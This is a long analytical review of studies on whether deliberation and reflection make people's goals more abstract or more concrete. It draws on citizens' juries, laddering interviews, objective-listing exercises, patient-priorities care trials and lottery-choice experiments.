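In *When Does Deliberation Begin?*, Goodin and Niemeyer (2003) used the questionnaire from the end of the third day to divide the jury's work into two phases. They found that attitudes changed more during the information phase, when jurors visited the site and heard witnesses, than during the formal discussion on the last day. They attribute much of the early change to "deliberation within", people's private weighing of reasons while they listen or look around.

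This seems to conflict with the New Haven experiment, in which people who had only read a briefing on property tax hardly changed their views until they discussed it. The two results are easier to reconcile given that the New Haven discussions included sessions with experts and the Queensland information phase included a good deal of talk. Before questioning each witness, the Queensland jurors withdrew for up to 20 minutes to work out what to ask. They also held four sessions of their own before the questionnaire on the third day. In both studies, opinions changed most while people were questioning experts and talking with each other, and neither study isolates the effect of silent reflection.

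The information phase also had the advantage of coming first and lasting three days, while the final discussion lasted one. Jurors who had already stopped supporting bitumen by Friday evening could not make that change during Saturday's discussion. To separate the effects, researchers would need some juries that discussed the issue before hearing any witnesses, or jurors who heard the witnesses on their own.

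### Measuring whether preferences fit reasons

Niemeyer later turned the Queensland questionnaire into a general test of whether people's preferences fit what they believe and value. The test, called the Deliberative Reason Index in *How Deliberation Happens* (Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues, 2023), compares people in pairs. Two jurors should agree about how to rank the options to the same degree that they agree about the considerations.

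For each pair of jurors, the researchers calculate one correlation between their answers to the statements and another between their rankings of the options, then plot the first against the second. A pair with equal correlations falls on the diagonal, which represents a perfect fit between preferences and reasons. The farther a pair is from the diagonal, the worse the fit. This distance is the difference between the two correlations divided by the square root of 2.

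For example, two of the Bloomfield jurors, listed as JAN and MAT in the published rankings, began with different preferences. On the first morning JAN most wanted to seal the road and least wanted to close it, while MAT most wanted to leave it alone and least wanted to seal it. The correlation between their rankings was -0.1. Four days later their rankings were identical, so the correlation was 1. Suppose, for illustration, that their answers to the statements had a correlation of 0.6 both times.

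| | Agreement on statements (supposed) | Agreement on options (actual) | Distance from perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.6 | -0.1 | 0.49 |
| After | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.28 |

Their fit has improved, although they now agree about the road slightly more than their reasons justify. Two people with a correlation of -0.5 on both measures would have a distance of zero, because they disagree about the road as much as they do about the considerations relevant to it. The index combines the distances for all the pairs in a group into a score that usually lies between 0 and 1. Random answers would give a score near 0.

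Niemeyer and colleagues applied the index to 19 forums, mostly in Australia, North America and Europe. The score rose in 16, and taking part raised it by about 0.11 on average. *How Deliberation Happens* gives the scores for each forum, including the only two studies with control groups.

| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Bloomfield Track jury | -0.07 | 0.49 |
| Uppsala study: groups briefed on how to deliberate | 0.34 | 0.53 |
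| Uppsala study: groups that set their own rules and had mental training | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| Uppsala study: control group | 0.40 | 0.28 |
| Australian jury on genome editing | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Genome editing: control group | 0.43 | 0.45 |

The Uppsala comparison is good evidence that taking part improves the fit, since the control group's score fell. The genome-editing comparison is weaker evidence, because the jury started below its control group and finished only just above it. Scores rose most in forums whose members began by working out their own rules for discussion. The Bloomfield jury had by far the largest rise, and Niemeyer and colleagues call it an extreme case.

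The index is weaker evidence against conformity than they suggest. They argue that if members fell in with the group, their preferences would converge without their reasons doing so, and the score would drop. That holds for a group that already agrees about as much on preferences as on reasons. But the Bloomfield jurors began by agreeing much more about the considerations than about the options, like JAN and MAT in the example, so almost anything that brought their rankings together would raise the score. Their rankings did converge, from ten different orderings among the 12 jurors at the start to five at the end. The jurors filled in the forms privately, which makes conformity less likely, but the index can't exclude it.

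The statements also mix values with beliefs about reefs and traffic, so a better fit may come from people correcting their factual beliefs. The researchers deliberately built the index to ignore what people's reasons are about, so a group that moved from roads to justice could get the same score as one that moved the other way. The index can show that a group's members already had fairly similar concerns and that their preferences later came to match those concerns, which is the pattern one would expect if people were uncovering what they wanted.

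### Panels that rank health goals

Health authorities often ask citizens to rank goals as well as policies, so their panels might be a better place to look for changes in goals. In *Does deliberation make a difference?*, Abelson, Eyles and colleagues (2003) studied a panel that helped set health goals for a community. They gave participants different opportunities to deliberate and compared the effects on their views in a controlled design. They concluded that views may become more open to change as people deliberate more, but that deliberation can also entrench them.

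Both outcomes are plausible in the same panel. Someone who has never thought about whether to put child health above clean air may be easy to persuade, while someone with a settled view may leave with better arguments for it. Because the organisers named the goals in advance, the study, like the ratings in deliberative polls, can show a change of priorities but not a move towards more abstract goals.

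In some panels, members are already thinking about abstract ends before the first meeting. Reckers-Droog and colleagues, in *How does participating in a deliberative citizens panel on healthcare priority setting*, studied 24 people who discussed in 2017 which treatments the Netherlands should pay for. Participants sorted statements before and after the panel, and the researchers grouped those who sorted them alike. Before the panel, there were three groups. One thought that access to care is a right and that only patients' needs should count. Another accepted that resources are scarce and wanted to spend them where patients would gain most health. The third favoured helping those in need, especially the young. The panel then spent its time on eight actual reimbursement decisions, in which members had to work out what their general principles implied for particular treatments.

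### Concern for other people

Many organisers hope that members will become more considerate of others, whether or not the level of their goals changes. Hughes and Pollard (2014), in *Changing hats*, reviewed the evidence for Sciencewise, a British programme of public dialogue on science, and found several cases of this. They caution that it does not happen in every setting and is not always good.

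Hughes and Pollard's cases include the deliberative polls on electricity and tax sharing, and a budget discussion in a conservative American state where residents recommended higher taxes to preserve public programmes. That recommendation surprised the researchers, but some of the residents presumably used the programmes. Hughes and Pollard also cite experiments on social dilemmas, in which each person gains by being selfish but everyone does better if all cooperate. Talking face to face is the most effective way to get people to cooperate in these experiments. The political scientist Tali Mendelberg, whose review Hughes and Pollard rely on, doubts that this shows a change in what people care about, because they may cooperate out of self-interest or because the group expects it.

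*Evaluating community deliberations about health research priorities*, by Michigan researchers, describes 47 groups in which 519 people from minority and underserved communities discussed what health researchers should study. When asked in later interviews what had affected them, participants said they had been particularly struck by hearing and understanding other people's points of view. They learned more about health disparities but not about health research. Understanding a neighbour's problem can lead people to give it weight, but does not always do so.

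Organisers also openly ask participants to be public-spirited. *Study Finds ‘Public Deliberation’ Effectively Captures Informed Views on Complex Health Policy*, from the American Institutes for Research, describes a trial that assigned 1,338 people to one of four deliberative methods or to reading materials alone. It lists three main components of public deliberation, one of which is encouraging participants to keep broader societal concerns in mind. Such encouragement could prime public-spirited answers, as the common-good framing of deliberative polls might.

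The Bloomfield organisers gave similar encouragement, asking jurors to consider what was best for the whole region, but did not repeat it when jurors ranked the options. Even so, Niemeyer and Blamey report that the jurors divided over what the common good was, rather than into those thinking of themselves and those thinking of the community. Few of them had a personal stake in the road, which most people in the region seldom use, and they had judged it as citizens from the start. The large change in their rankings is therefore not a shift from self-interest to concern for the public.

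### From principles to measures

Climate assemblies generally begin with an abstract end and finish with a list of concrete measures, the reverse of the claimed move from concrete measures to abstract ends. The best-known example is France's Citizens' Convention for Climate, which met from October 2019 to June 2020. The government asked its 150 members how to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40% from their 1990 level by 2030, "in a spirit of social justice". Members divided into five groups, on transport, housing, food, consumption, and work and production. They produced 149 proposals, including a lower speed limit on motorways and an end to short domestic flights where passengers could take a train instead.

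Climate Assembly UK, whose 108 members met over six weekends in 2020, moved from a general goal to specific policies in two steps. Parliament had already set the target of net zero emissions by 2050, and House of Commons committees asked the assembly how the country should reach it. Members first agreed on 25 principles, including fairness within the UK, and then recommended policies on travel, homes, food and energy. One was a tax that increases with how often and how far someone flies. Fairness could support this tax, but it could equally support leaving cheap flights alone so that poorer families can still afford a holiday. Members therefore had to decide what they meant by fairness when they wrote the policy.

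This is not evidence that reflection makes people's goals more concrete, because the organisers had set the goal before anyone arrived, divided the work by sector and asked for policies. A member who came to care less about emissions and more about the survival of her village, for example, would have had trouble fitting that into a report on net zero. The French members did make one very general proposal, to write the fight against climate change into Article 1 of the constitution, but it also served the goal they had been given.

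Hughes and Pollard describe a budget exercise with the same structure. In June 2010, about 3,000 Americans in 19 communities spent a day working out how to reduce the federal deficit. Conservatives became more willing to raise taxes on the very wealthy, and liberals became more willing to accept a 5% cut in discretionary programmes. The evaluators suggest that the shared objective helped both sides compromise. That objective was part of the task, and people who thought the deficit unimportant had little chance to say so.

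People who reject the goal they are given can also leave. At one of the forums Niemeyer and colleagues analysed, on climate change, the firmest sceptics began to argue strategically when decision-makers were in the room. They left once they saw that their views would not prevail, and the group's score on the index then improved. Comparing only the members who stayed until the end would overstate how much agreement about goals the forum produced.

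Schritt (2025), in *The Futures of Deliberative Democracy*, takes the criticism much further, describing citizens' assemblies as a "consensus machine" whose procedures condense many contributions into a few outputs that everyone can accept. He argues that they often serve elites. The Bloomfield jury is a counterexample to the strong version of the consensus claim, since it ended in a 7 to 5 split and one juror took the lack of a definite solution as a sign that the process had worked. Schritt has a good case on the narrower point about the agenda. The Bloomfield organisers listed the ends the jurors should consider, then asked them to rank five options for a road. Jurors could change which option they preferred, but the form had no space for ends that were not on the list.

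## Interviews that ask why, and exercises in listing objectives

Some researchers let people name their own ends instead of choosing from a list. In laddering, an interviewer starts with something a person likes and keeps asking why it matters until the person names an end. Decision analysts, who help people and organisations with difficult choices, ask them to list everything they hope to achieve. Both methods begin with people's own words, so they come closer to testing the claim about abstraction than ranking five options for a road does.

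### From flavoured chips to self-esteem

The psychologist Dennis Hinkle described the method behind laddering in his 1965 dissertation, according to the entry *Laddering* in The Internet Encyclopaedia of Personal Construct Psychology. Market researchers later adopted it to find out what buyers get from a product beyond its obvious features. *Laddering Theory, Method, Analysis, and Interpretation* (Reynolds and Gutman, 1988) sets out the marketing version step by step.

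The interviewer first asks how brands differ, often by naming three and asking what two of them have in common that the third lacks. The respondent says which side of each difference she prefers. The interviewer picks a few of these preferences, asks "Why is that important to you?" and then asks the same question about each answer. Analysts later sort the answers into attributes of the product, consequences for the person and personal values. An interview usually takes 60 to 75 minutes.

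A woman in a study of salty snacks gave answers that form the following ladder, starting from the bottom rung.

| Level | What she said, in paraphrase |
|---|---|
| Attribute | I like the flavoured chips |
| Attribute | They have a strong taste |
| Consequence | I eat fewer of them |
| Consequence | I don't put on weight |
| Consequence | I have a better figure |
| Value | I think better of myself |

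Her answers moved from a concrete good to an abstract end but did not become more public-spirited. Along the way she mentioned her appearance, which self-determination theory counts as an extrinsic goal.

### Combining ladders into a map

Companies want to know about their customers as a group, so analysts combine the ladders. They give similar answers a shared label. For example, "not too drunk" and "not too tired" both become "avoid the negatives of alcohol". They then count how often each answer leads to each other answer, directly or through other answers. They draw a map with attributes at the bottom and values at the top, adding a line for every link that enough people made, usually at least three to five when there are 50 to 60 respondents.

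Reynolds and Gutman demonstrate this with made-up data on wine coolers, bottled drinks of wine mixed with fruit juice. The data consist of 67 ladders, one per respondent. One route on the map runs from carbonation to self-esteem.

| Link | Ladders with this direct link |
|---|---|
| Carbonation → refreshing | 10 |
| Refreshing → thirst-quenching | 10 |
| Thirst-quenching → reward | 14 |
| Reward → impressing others | 11 |
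| Impressing others → self-esteem | 9 |

Only four of the 67 ladders contained both carbonation and self-esteem, even though every link between them on the map looks well supported, because different people supplied different parts of the route. The map also connects crispness to self-esteem, although Reynolds and Gutman point out that no respondent mentioned both. A map like this can show that many customers think of a drink as a reward, but it is poor evidence of what any one customer ultimately wants.

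### Why laddering moves upwards

An interviewer who only asks why can only lead people to more abstract answers, so a rise in abstraction during a laddering interview is not evidence that reflection makes goals more abstract. Reynolds and Gutman's instructions to interviewers strengthen this objection. They describe a respondent who answers at the same level of abstraction or a lower one as "waffling", and list this among the ways people avoid sensitive questions. They advise interviewers to leave a line of questioning when the answers stop becoming more abstract, and perhaps come back to it later. In a study of fast-food restaurants, respondents compared them on obvious features, such as hamburgers versus chicken, and these comparisons did not lead to more abstract answers. The researchers therefore changed the opening questions, asking people to imagine particular occasions, such as stopping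 for lunch with their children after shopping.

The method can still serve its original purpose. The interviewer's question pushes people towards some value, but they choose which one, such as family or self-esteem. People also don't always go along with it. Reynolds and Gutman say that about three-quarters of respondents produce two or three ladders, and the rest cannot get beyond one.

*Advanced*, a background page for a laddering program, explains that interviewers can ladder upwards to reach higher-level goals or downwards to get explanations. This suggests a fairer test of the claim. Researchers could ask one group why they want a thing, another how they would like to get it, and a third to say more, then ask everyone the original open question again. If the third group's answers also became more abstract, the word "why" could not be responsible. The same control would be useful in any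 interview with follow-up questions, including those Anthropic has conducted using an AI interviewer.

### Invented rungs

Reynolds and Gutman acknowledge that people often have no ready answer when an interviewer asks why something matters. They describe several ways to help, such as asking what the person would do without the product, and say that respondents then typically "discover" a reason they had not been aware of. Their example interviews also fit the explanation that people make up a reason because the interviewer is waiting for one.

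One respondent says that he likes the carbonation in a wine cooler but sees no benefit in it. When the interviewer stays silent, he decides that carbonation makes the drink crisp and refreshing, especially after mowing the lawn, and that drinking it is like a reward for a chore. The analyst records the value as accomplishment. Another respondent drinks wine coolers at friends' houses "just because they have them". Asked why the friends serve them, he guesses that they want to impress people and that it has to do with their self-esteem. The ladder ends in the self-esteem of friends who were not interviewed. The respondent's first answer probably best explains why he was drinking wine coolers.

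A third example is more convincing. A man likes a wine cooler after work because it fills him up. With beer he would keep drinking, fall asleep early and miss the chance to talk to his wife once the children are in bed. The analyst records the value as a good family life. An interviewer could check this by offering him lemonade, which would leave him at least as awake. If he turned it down, that would show he also wants something else from the drink, such as the taste he mentioned at the start.

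Reynolds and Gutman report another reason for caution, which is that people were poor at recognising the level of abstraction at which they judged brands. Researchers found this with a statistical method that compares people's preferences among brands with their ratings of those brands on each rung of the ladder, to find which rung best accounts for the preferences. Someone may sincerely say that she buys chips for her self-esteem but choose between brands on taste.

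### Free interviews, fixed forms and repeat interviews

Researchers can also collect ladders with a fixed form, on paper or on a screen, in which people write down a reason, then a reason for that reason, and so on. They call this "hard" laddering, and they call a free interview "soft" laddering. With a form, everyone gets the same questions and there is no interviewer to coax them. In an interview, the interviewer may coax a reluctant respondent by confiding something personal, usually invented, which Reynolds and Gutman call the most dangerous of the techniques they describe for such respondents. But a form with five empty boxes may itself prompt people to think of five reasons.

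The form can also determine how abstract the final answer is. The program described in *Advanced* stops after two levels because further questions can quickly reach core beliefs that people may not want to discuss, and software can't tell when someone is uncomfortable. A person who would have reached "a good family life" on the fourth question would therefore finish with a more concrete answer.

Phillips and Reynolds (2009), in *A hard look at hard laddering*, reviewed studies of whether people's answers form the hierarchy the theory predicts. They argue that results are clearer when researchers keep to the method's basic assumptions. This is plausible, but Reynolds helped create the method, and a finding that depends on following its rules closely could be a product of those rules.

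Reynolds and Gutman recommend checking reliability by having several people code the same answers. This can show whether coders agree about what a respondent said, but not whether she would say it again a month later. Hinkle thought that people's more abstract ideas about the world are more resistant to change. If he was right, repeated interviews should reach much the same values even when the more concrete answers leading to them differ.

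One difficulty is that people often want a thing for several reasons. In *What Makes Goals Choiceworthy?*, Fowers, Cohen and colleagues interviewed 11 college graduates three times over four months about why their goals mattered to them. The graduates had joined a programme that places teachers in poor schools, and the researchers chose them because they had probably thought hard about their goals. They gave several reasons for each goal, often of quite different kinds. Fowers and colleagues also cite a study by Yeager and Bundick in which 68% of adolescents gave more than one type of reason for the work they hoped to do. Because a single ladder follows only one reason at a time, the woman with the flavoured chips might talk about her figure in March and about treating her children in April without having changed her mind.

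### Means objectives and fundamental objectives

The decision analyst Ralph Keeney thinks people usually make the mistake of comparing the options in front of them before they have worked out what they want. His alternative, value-focused thinking, distinguishes fundamental objectives, which matter in themselves for the decision at hand, from means objectives, which matter because they help to achieve other objectives. People use fundamental objectives to judge their options and means objectives to think of new ones.

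Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2008), in *Generating Objectives*, illustrate the distinction with education. "Increase my knowledge" is a means objective for someone who takes a course only to get a pay rise, and whose fundamental objective is "increase my salary." It is a fundamental objective for someone who enjoys knowing about the subject, so the wording of an objective is not enough to classify it.

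A fundamental objective is fundamental only for the decision at hand, so it is not necessarily a final end. When someone is choosing a course, it can be right to stop asking why at salary, even though hardly anyone wants a salary for its own sake. In a laddering interview about the same course, the person would also have to explain what the money was for.

Fundamental objectives aren't always more abstract than the means of achieving them. People who draft air pollution standards usually focus on parts per million of each pollutant, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Creativity in Decision Making with Value-Focused Thinking*. If they asked those affected about their values, they would also hear about health and visibility. A resident's wish to see the hills is closer to a fundamental objective than a pollutant level is, and it is at least as concrete.

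*Value-Focused Thinking versus Alternative-Focused Thinking* (Leon, 1999) compared two groups that structured objectives for the same decision, one starting from values and the other from the available alternatives, with 14 independent assessments for each group. According to Bond and colleagues' summary, the group that started from values produced a more inclusive picture of the decision. This could mean that their list had more general aims, more specific ones, or both.

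### What people leave off their lists

Bond and colleagues measured how many objectives people miss when they list what matters to them. In their first study, full-time MBA students from eight American universities imagined they had not yet picked a business school, then listed every objective relevant to the choice. Next, they saw a master list of 28 possible objectives and ticked those that mattered to them. They then matched their own list to the ticked items, which showed the ones they had left out.

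The second study repeated this with executive MBA students and a master list of 31 objectives. The third study looked at a decision that participants had not yet made. First-year students who were looking for a summer internship had a week to think about their objectives before they saw a list of 29. They received a reminder halfway through the week and were encouraged to consult other people.

| | Business school, full-time students | Business school, executive students | Summer internship |
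|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 62 | 70 | 28 |
| Objectives ticked as relevant | 13.6 | 14.3 | 14.8 |
| Already on the person's own list | 6.0 | 6.6 | 6.8 |
| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In all three studies, people had left out more than half of the objectives they later said were relevant. The omitted objectives mattered to them. When the executive students ranked their top ten objectives by e-mail about a week later, 35% put first an objective they had not originally listed. The internship students gave an average rating of 7.4 out of 9 to the objectives they had thought of themselves and 6.8 to those they had only recognised.

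Some of the gap may come from the list itself. People tick plausible items more readily than they think of them, and an applicant who reads "alumni support" may decide only then that it matters. Bond and colleagues reply that participants were anonymous and would be unlikely to rate an objective highly if they had ticked it only to look thorough. They also added an objective that no one had mentioned, mentoring other employees, to the internship ratings, and it scored only 2.9. This shows that students paid attention when rating objectives, but not that they had ticked carefully, because the item was not on the master list. A better check would be to put several plausible but unimportant objectives on that list and count how many people ticked them.

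A case from business avoids part of this problem, because the extra objectives came from colleagues rather than researchers. In 1995 Keeney interviewed 12 executives about the aims of Seagate Software, a new company formed from about a dozen acquisitions. He spoke with each for about an hour and later sent them a written list to correct and add to. Together they named 39 specific objectives, but on average each named only 14, or 36%. The managers then agreed that the combined list represented what the company wanted to achieve. But agreeing that a company should have an aim is easier than adopting one for oneself, and executives with different jobs would naturally mention different things.

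The additions were more numerous, but nobody has shown that they were more abstract. Bond and colleagues chose not to separate means from fundamental objectives, since the same objective can be either, and they say that people seem to have overlooked both kinds. The master lists were also mixed. The internship list included feeling pride in a prestigious placement, but also good pay, a specific location and help with a work visa. Some participants' own lists may have been more general than the master list, because the researchers allowed for people who matched one very general objective of their own to several specific ones. Reading the master list would have made those people's goals more concrete.

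Bond, Carlson and Keeney (2010), in *Improving the generation of decision objectives*, tried several ways to get people to list more objectives without showing them the answers. The two that worked best were giving people the names of categories of objectives and challenging them to do better while warning that they had missed important ones. Both raised the number of objectives without affecting their quality. Keeney had used categories similarly in his interviews at Seagate, asking, for example, what the company's objectives were for its customers. A category name prompts people to move from a general idea to particular objectives.

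### From what matters to a plan for the week

Whether people start with concrete goods depends on what an interviewer asks. They talk about flavour when asked about chips, but are often vague when asked about their lives. *What Role Can Trained Volunteers Add to Chronic Disease Care of Immigrants?* describes a programme in which volunteers asked patients open questions about their life and health goals, with no guidance on how to answer. Most of the goals were not specific, measurable or tied to a time, and only 52% of patients named at least one that met the programme's standard for a workable goal.

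People may be vaguest about what they value most. In an experiment for his dissertation, *The Maieutics of Goal Articulation*, Whitmore (2000) found that people stated more explicit goals for the areas of life they ranked as less important. He suggests that people find important goals daunting and turn to safer ones. For example, a man might have a detailed plan for his garden but none for his marriage, even though his marriage matters more to him.

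Vague answers are a problem for doctors. Many older people have several long-term illnesses, and the treatment for one can interfere with another or take up time they would rather spend differently. *Patient-Centered Priorities for Older Adults in Ambulatory Care* reports on a large study of walk-in clinics in 35 American states, in which about 80% of patients chose something other than their own health as what mattered most. It cautions that one broad category may not be enough to plan someone's care. For example, a doctor who knows only that a patient values her family can't tell from that whether to change her painkillers.

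Patients, clinicians and health-system experts together developed Patient Priorities Care, which starts with such values and moves to more specific goals. *Outcome Goals and Health Care Preferences of Older Adults* (Tinetti, Costello and colleagues, 2021) describes the conversation, which takes 20 to 30 minutes with a trained nurse or case manager.

1. The facilitator asks what matters most, with questions such as "When you have a good day, what happens?"
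2. The patient turns these values into as many as three goals, which should be specific, realistic and something a doctor can act on.
3. The patient says which symptoms or health problems get in the way of each goal.
4. The patient names up to three treatments or other healthcare tasks that help and are manageable, and up to three that are a burden or don't help.
5. The facilitator puts the results in the patient's health record, and the doctor uses them when deciding what to start, stop or continue.

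The facilitators begin with values because these tend to stay the same, while goals often change with a person's health. This is close to Hinkle's view of abstract ideas, but here the stability of values is a reason to start with them rather than end with them.

In a large primary care practice in Connecticut, 163 patients with an average age of 78 named 459 goals. The most common kind, at 24%, was doing things with family and friends, such as playing with great-grandchildren or cooking dinner for the children once a month. Others wanted to play golf again, go to the casino every week or drive to the opera house four times a year. Only 27 goals, or about 6%, were too general to name an activity, and 20 of these were to live independently or stay in their own home. Patients said that a health problem, most often pain, stood in the way of 68% of their goals.

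Facilitators told patients that goals "need to be specific and realistic" and prompted them until their goals were, so this is not evidence that reflection itself makes goals concrete. For the same reason, laddering is not evidence that reflection makes goals abstract. Together, the two methods show how much the direction of the questions matters. The man with the wine cooler started with a drink and ended with a good family life, while a woman who started by talking about her family might end with dinner for her children once a month. Both may still want what they wanted at the start, since each pair of answers could describe the same goal at two levels of abstraction.

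Patients sometimes changed their priorities during the exercise. *Acceptability and use of an online health priorities self-identification tool* quotes a participant who at first thought that staying out of hospital mattered most. While working through the questions, they realised that nothing was about to put them there, and they reconsidered what should come first. Staying out of hospital became less urgent because they saw less risk of being admitted, but there is no sign that they disliked hospitals any less.

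### Whether working downwards improves care

If specific goals reflect what patients want, care that follows those goals should burden patients less and help them do more of what they named. Two trials have tested parts of this prediction, each by comparing a clinic that used the method with one that did not.

*Association of Patient Priorities-Aligned Decision-Making With Patient Outcomes* (Tinetti, Naik and colleagues, 2019) compared the 163 Connecticut patients with 203 who received usual care at another site of the same practice. Patients rated the burden of their treatment on a scale from 0 to 150. Over a follow-up of up to nine months, the score fell by 5 points more in the group that used the method. After statistical weighting, 52% of that group had at least one medicine stopped, compared with 34% of the usual-care group. Doctors were also less likely to order tests for patients who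 used the method. The two groups did not differ in how far patients felt they had shared in decisions.

*Patient Priorities–Aligned Care for Older Adults With Multiple Conditions* (Tinetti, Hashmi and colleagues, 2024) reports the second trial, which was held at the Cleveland Clinic during the COVID-19 pandemic and enrolled 264 of a planned 500 patients. After nine months, the difference in treatment burden again favoured the method by about 5 points, but in this smaller sample it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Patients' ability to take part in social activities, the outcome closest to the goals people had named in Connecticut, was almost the same in both groups, at 21.9 and 21.6 on a scale from 6 to 30. The researchers had accidentally left this measure out of the first interview, so they could not compare how much each group had changed.

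Neither trial assigned patients or clinics at random, so differences between the clinics could explain some of the results. The University of North Carolina planned a trial with 20 randomly assigned clinicians, but the organisers withdrew it before enrolling anyone because they couldn't find enough practices to take part, according to the registry entry *Patient Priorities Care-North Carolina (PPC-NC)*. The method has spread anyway, and *Dissemination of Patient Priorities Care* (Ritchey, Kiefer and colleagues, 2025) reports that the US veterans' health system has promoted it nationally with training, funding and templates for health records.

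The trials also leave open whether starting from values changes patients' goals. Both compared the whole method with usual care, which did not include the exercise. A patient who wants to play golf again might have said so if the nurse had just asked what she would like to be able to do. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning patients to be asked either about their values first or directly about activities, then comparing the goals they name and how many they still want a few months later.

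## Preference experiments that let people revise their answers

In some experiments, economists ask participants which general principles they accept, record their choices in particular cases and point out any conflict. Participants can then change the principle, the choices, both or neither, whereas a laddering interviewer leads people towards abstract values and a Patient Priorities Care nurse leads them towards concrete goals. If reflection leads people to favour the abstract over the concrete, participants should usually change their choices.

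The principles in these experiments are rules for choosing between gambles, so the results are better evidence of how people reason than of what they want from life. Another method, group valuation, comes closer to everyday goals. Researchers ask people what they would pay to protect a piece of nature, have them discuss the question, and then ask again.

### Two choices that do not fit together

The best-known conflict comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. A player chooses between lotteries A and B, then between C and D. One ball drawn from a bag of 100 numbered balls determines the outcome.

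| Lottery | Ball 1 | Balls 2 to 11 | Balls 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Many people choose A, because it guarantees them a fortune. They then choose D, because they will probably win nothing either way and might as well try for the larger prize.

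These two choices break the independence principle, which holds that a result two options share should make no difference to the choice between them. A pays the same as B on balls 12 to 100, and C pays the same as D. On the other 11 balls, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D. Someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

The conflict does not depend on how much the player likes money. Let u($1m) stand for the value she puts on a million dollars, and so on for the other prizes. If she weighs each prize by its probability, choosing A over B means that

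u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0) + 0.89 u($1m).

Subtracting 0.89 u($1m) from both sides leaves

0.11 u($1m) > 0.10 u($5m) + 0.01 u($0).

Choosing D over C means that

0.10 u($5m) + 0.90 u($0) > 0.11 u($1m) + 0.89 u($0).

Subtracting 0.89 u($0) from both sides gives the earlier inequality with the sign reversed, so no set of values can justify both choices.

The American statistician Leonard Savage had built the principle into his theory of rational choice, but he broke it when Allais showed him a problem of this kind. He then convinced himself that he had made an error, so he kept the principle and changed his choice. Allais thought the original choices were reasonable. Dietrich, Staras and Sugden examine how Savage reached his conclusion in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning*.

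A conflict like Savage's tests more directly than a deliberative poll or a jury whether the concrete or the abstract gives way, because the person sees both at once. But independence is not an abstract end like safety or fairness, and Savage presumably wanted the money just as much afterwards. A player who drops the principle and sticks with A and D is also not necessarily siding with the concrete, since they may have an abstract reason, such as peace of mind.

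### What people change when they see the conflict

In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) put 110 people, mostly students at Ohio State University, through three stages. Participants first looked at six rules, including independence and transitivity (anyone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C). For each rule, they said whether they wanted the experimenters to apply it on their behalf or preferred to choose for themselves. They did not yet know which lotteries the rule would apply to, only that the prizes would be between $0 and $30.

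Participants then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules when choosing between them. Finally, they saw on a screen each conflict between their choices and a rule, and could change their choices, drop the rule or leave everything as it was. Any of these decisions could determine what they earned, so they had a reason to take each one seriously.

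To check whether some people might accept any rule an experimenter offered, the researchers included the reverse of each rule, such as preferring C to A after preferring A to B and B to C. About 85% of participants accepted the standard rules, and about 10% accepted the reversed ones. The researchers later tested independence and its reverse on another 500 people online.

| Rule in conflict with the person's choices | Conflicts | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict | Other |
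|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six standard rules, laboratory | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% | 3% |
| Independence, laboratory | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% | 3% |
| Independence, online | 471 | 31% | 24% | 40% | 5% |
| Reverse of independence, laboratory | 29 | 24% | 28% | 38% | 10% |
| Reverse of independence, online | 216 | 31% | 22% | 41% | 6% |

Across the six standard rules, people changed their choices more than three times as often as they dropped the rule, which supports the idea that people revise specific choices to fit general rules. The evidence is much weaker for independence, where the most common response in both experiments was to leave the conflict unresolved. In the online experiment, people who had accepted the reverse of independence changed their choices to fit it just as often as others did to fit independence, so participants may have been deferring to whichever rule was on the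 screen.

The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, with questions that have tempting wrong answers. When below-average scorers saw that their choices conflicted with independence, they changed their choices in 36% of cases and dropped the rule in 17%. Above-average scorers changed their choices in 27% of cases and dropped the rule in 30%. People who dropped the rule also took 41 seconds before their first click, compared with 28 for those who changed their choices. These results are the opposite of what one would expect if reflection favoured abstract principles. However, they are only correlations, and Nielsen and Rehbeck point out that the slower participants may have been confused.

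Some people probably left conflicts unresolved because they were tired. In the laboratory, participants left 31% of conflicts unresolved at their first opportunity to revise and 40% at their last, a difference that could be due to chance. In a version that charged people $1 to choose without a rule, which gave them more conflicts to work through, the unresolved share rose from 33% to 65%.

Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one rule at a time. People revised towards the standard rule significantly more often than towards its reverse for only two of the six rules, transitivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The latter is a different principle from independence, despite the similar name. Under it, someone who picks lottery A from a set of three should still pick A when one of the other two is removed.

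Bayle and colleagues then tested this second rule on 451 new people online. Participants who had accepted the rule and broken it changed their choices to fit it in 21% of cases on average, compared with 7% for the reversed rule. The rule's content therefore matters, but participants left most violations unchanged even after being reminded of the rule. 51% of participants had accepted the reversed rule, so many may not have understood what they were agreeing to.

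The null results for the other rules are less informative. In the original laboratory data, people changed their choices in 79% of conflicts with the rule that one should choose the same way when a pair is repeated. Only seven conflicts involved the reverse rule, too few for a useful comparison.

Bayle and colleagues suggest both that people reject the independence principle and that they struggle to see how it applies to mixtures of lotteries. Only the first would mean that people gave up an abstract principle to keep their choices, because people who don't see how the principle applies have not weighed it against those choices.

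### Giving people a reason to break the rule

In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) responded to criticism that the Ohio design favoured the standard rules. The reversed rules may have made the standard ones look more sensible, and only people who had accepted a rule and then broken it could revise their answers. They therefore showed 237 participants at the University of Bonn only four standard rules, excluding independence, and let them review all the relevant choices. They also used lotteries where people might have a good reason to make the wrong choice, such as the pair below.

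| | 18% chance | 20% chance | 42% chance | 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lottery | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Second lottery | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

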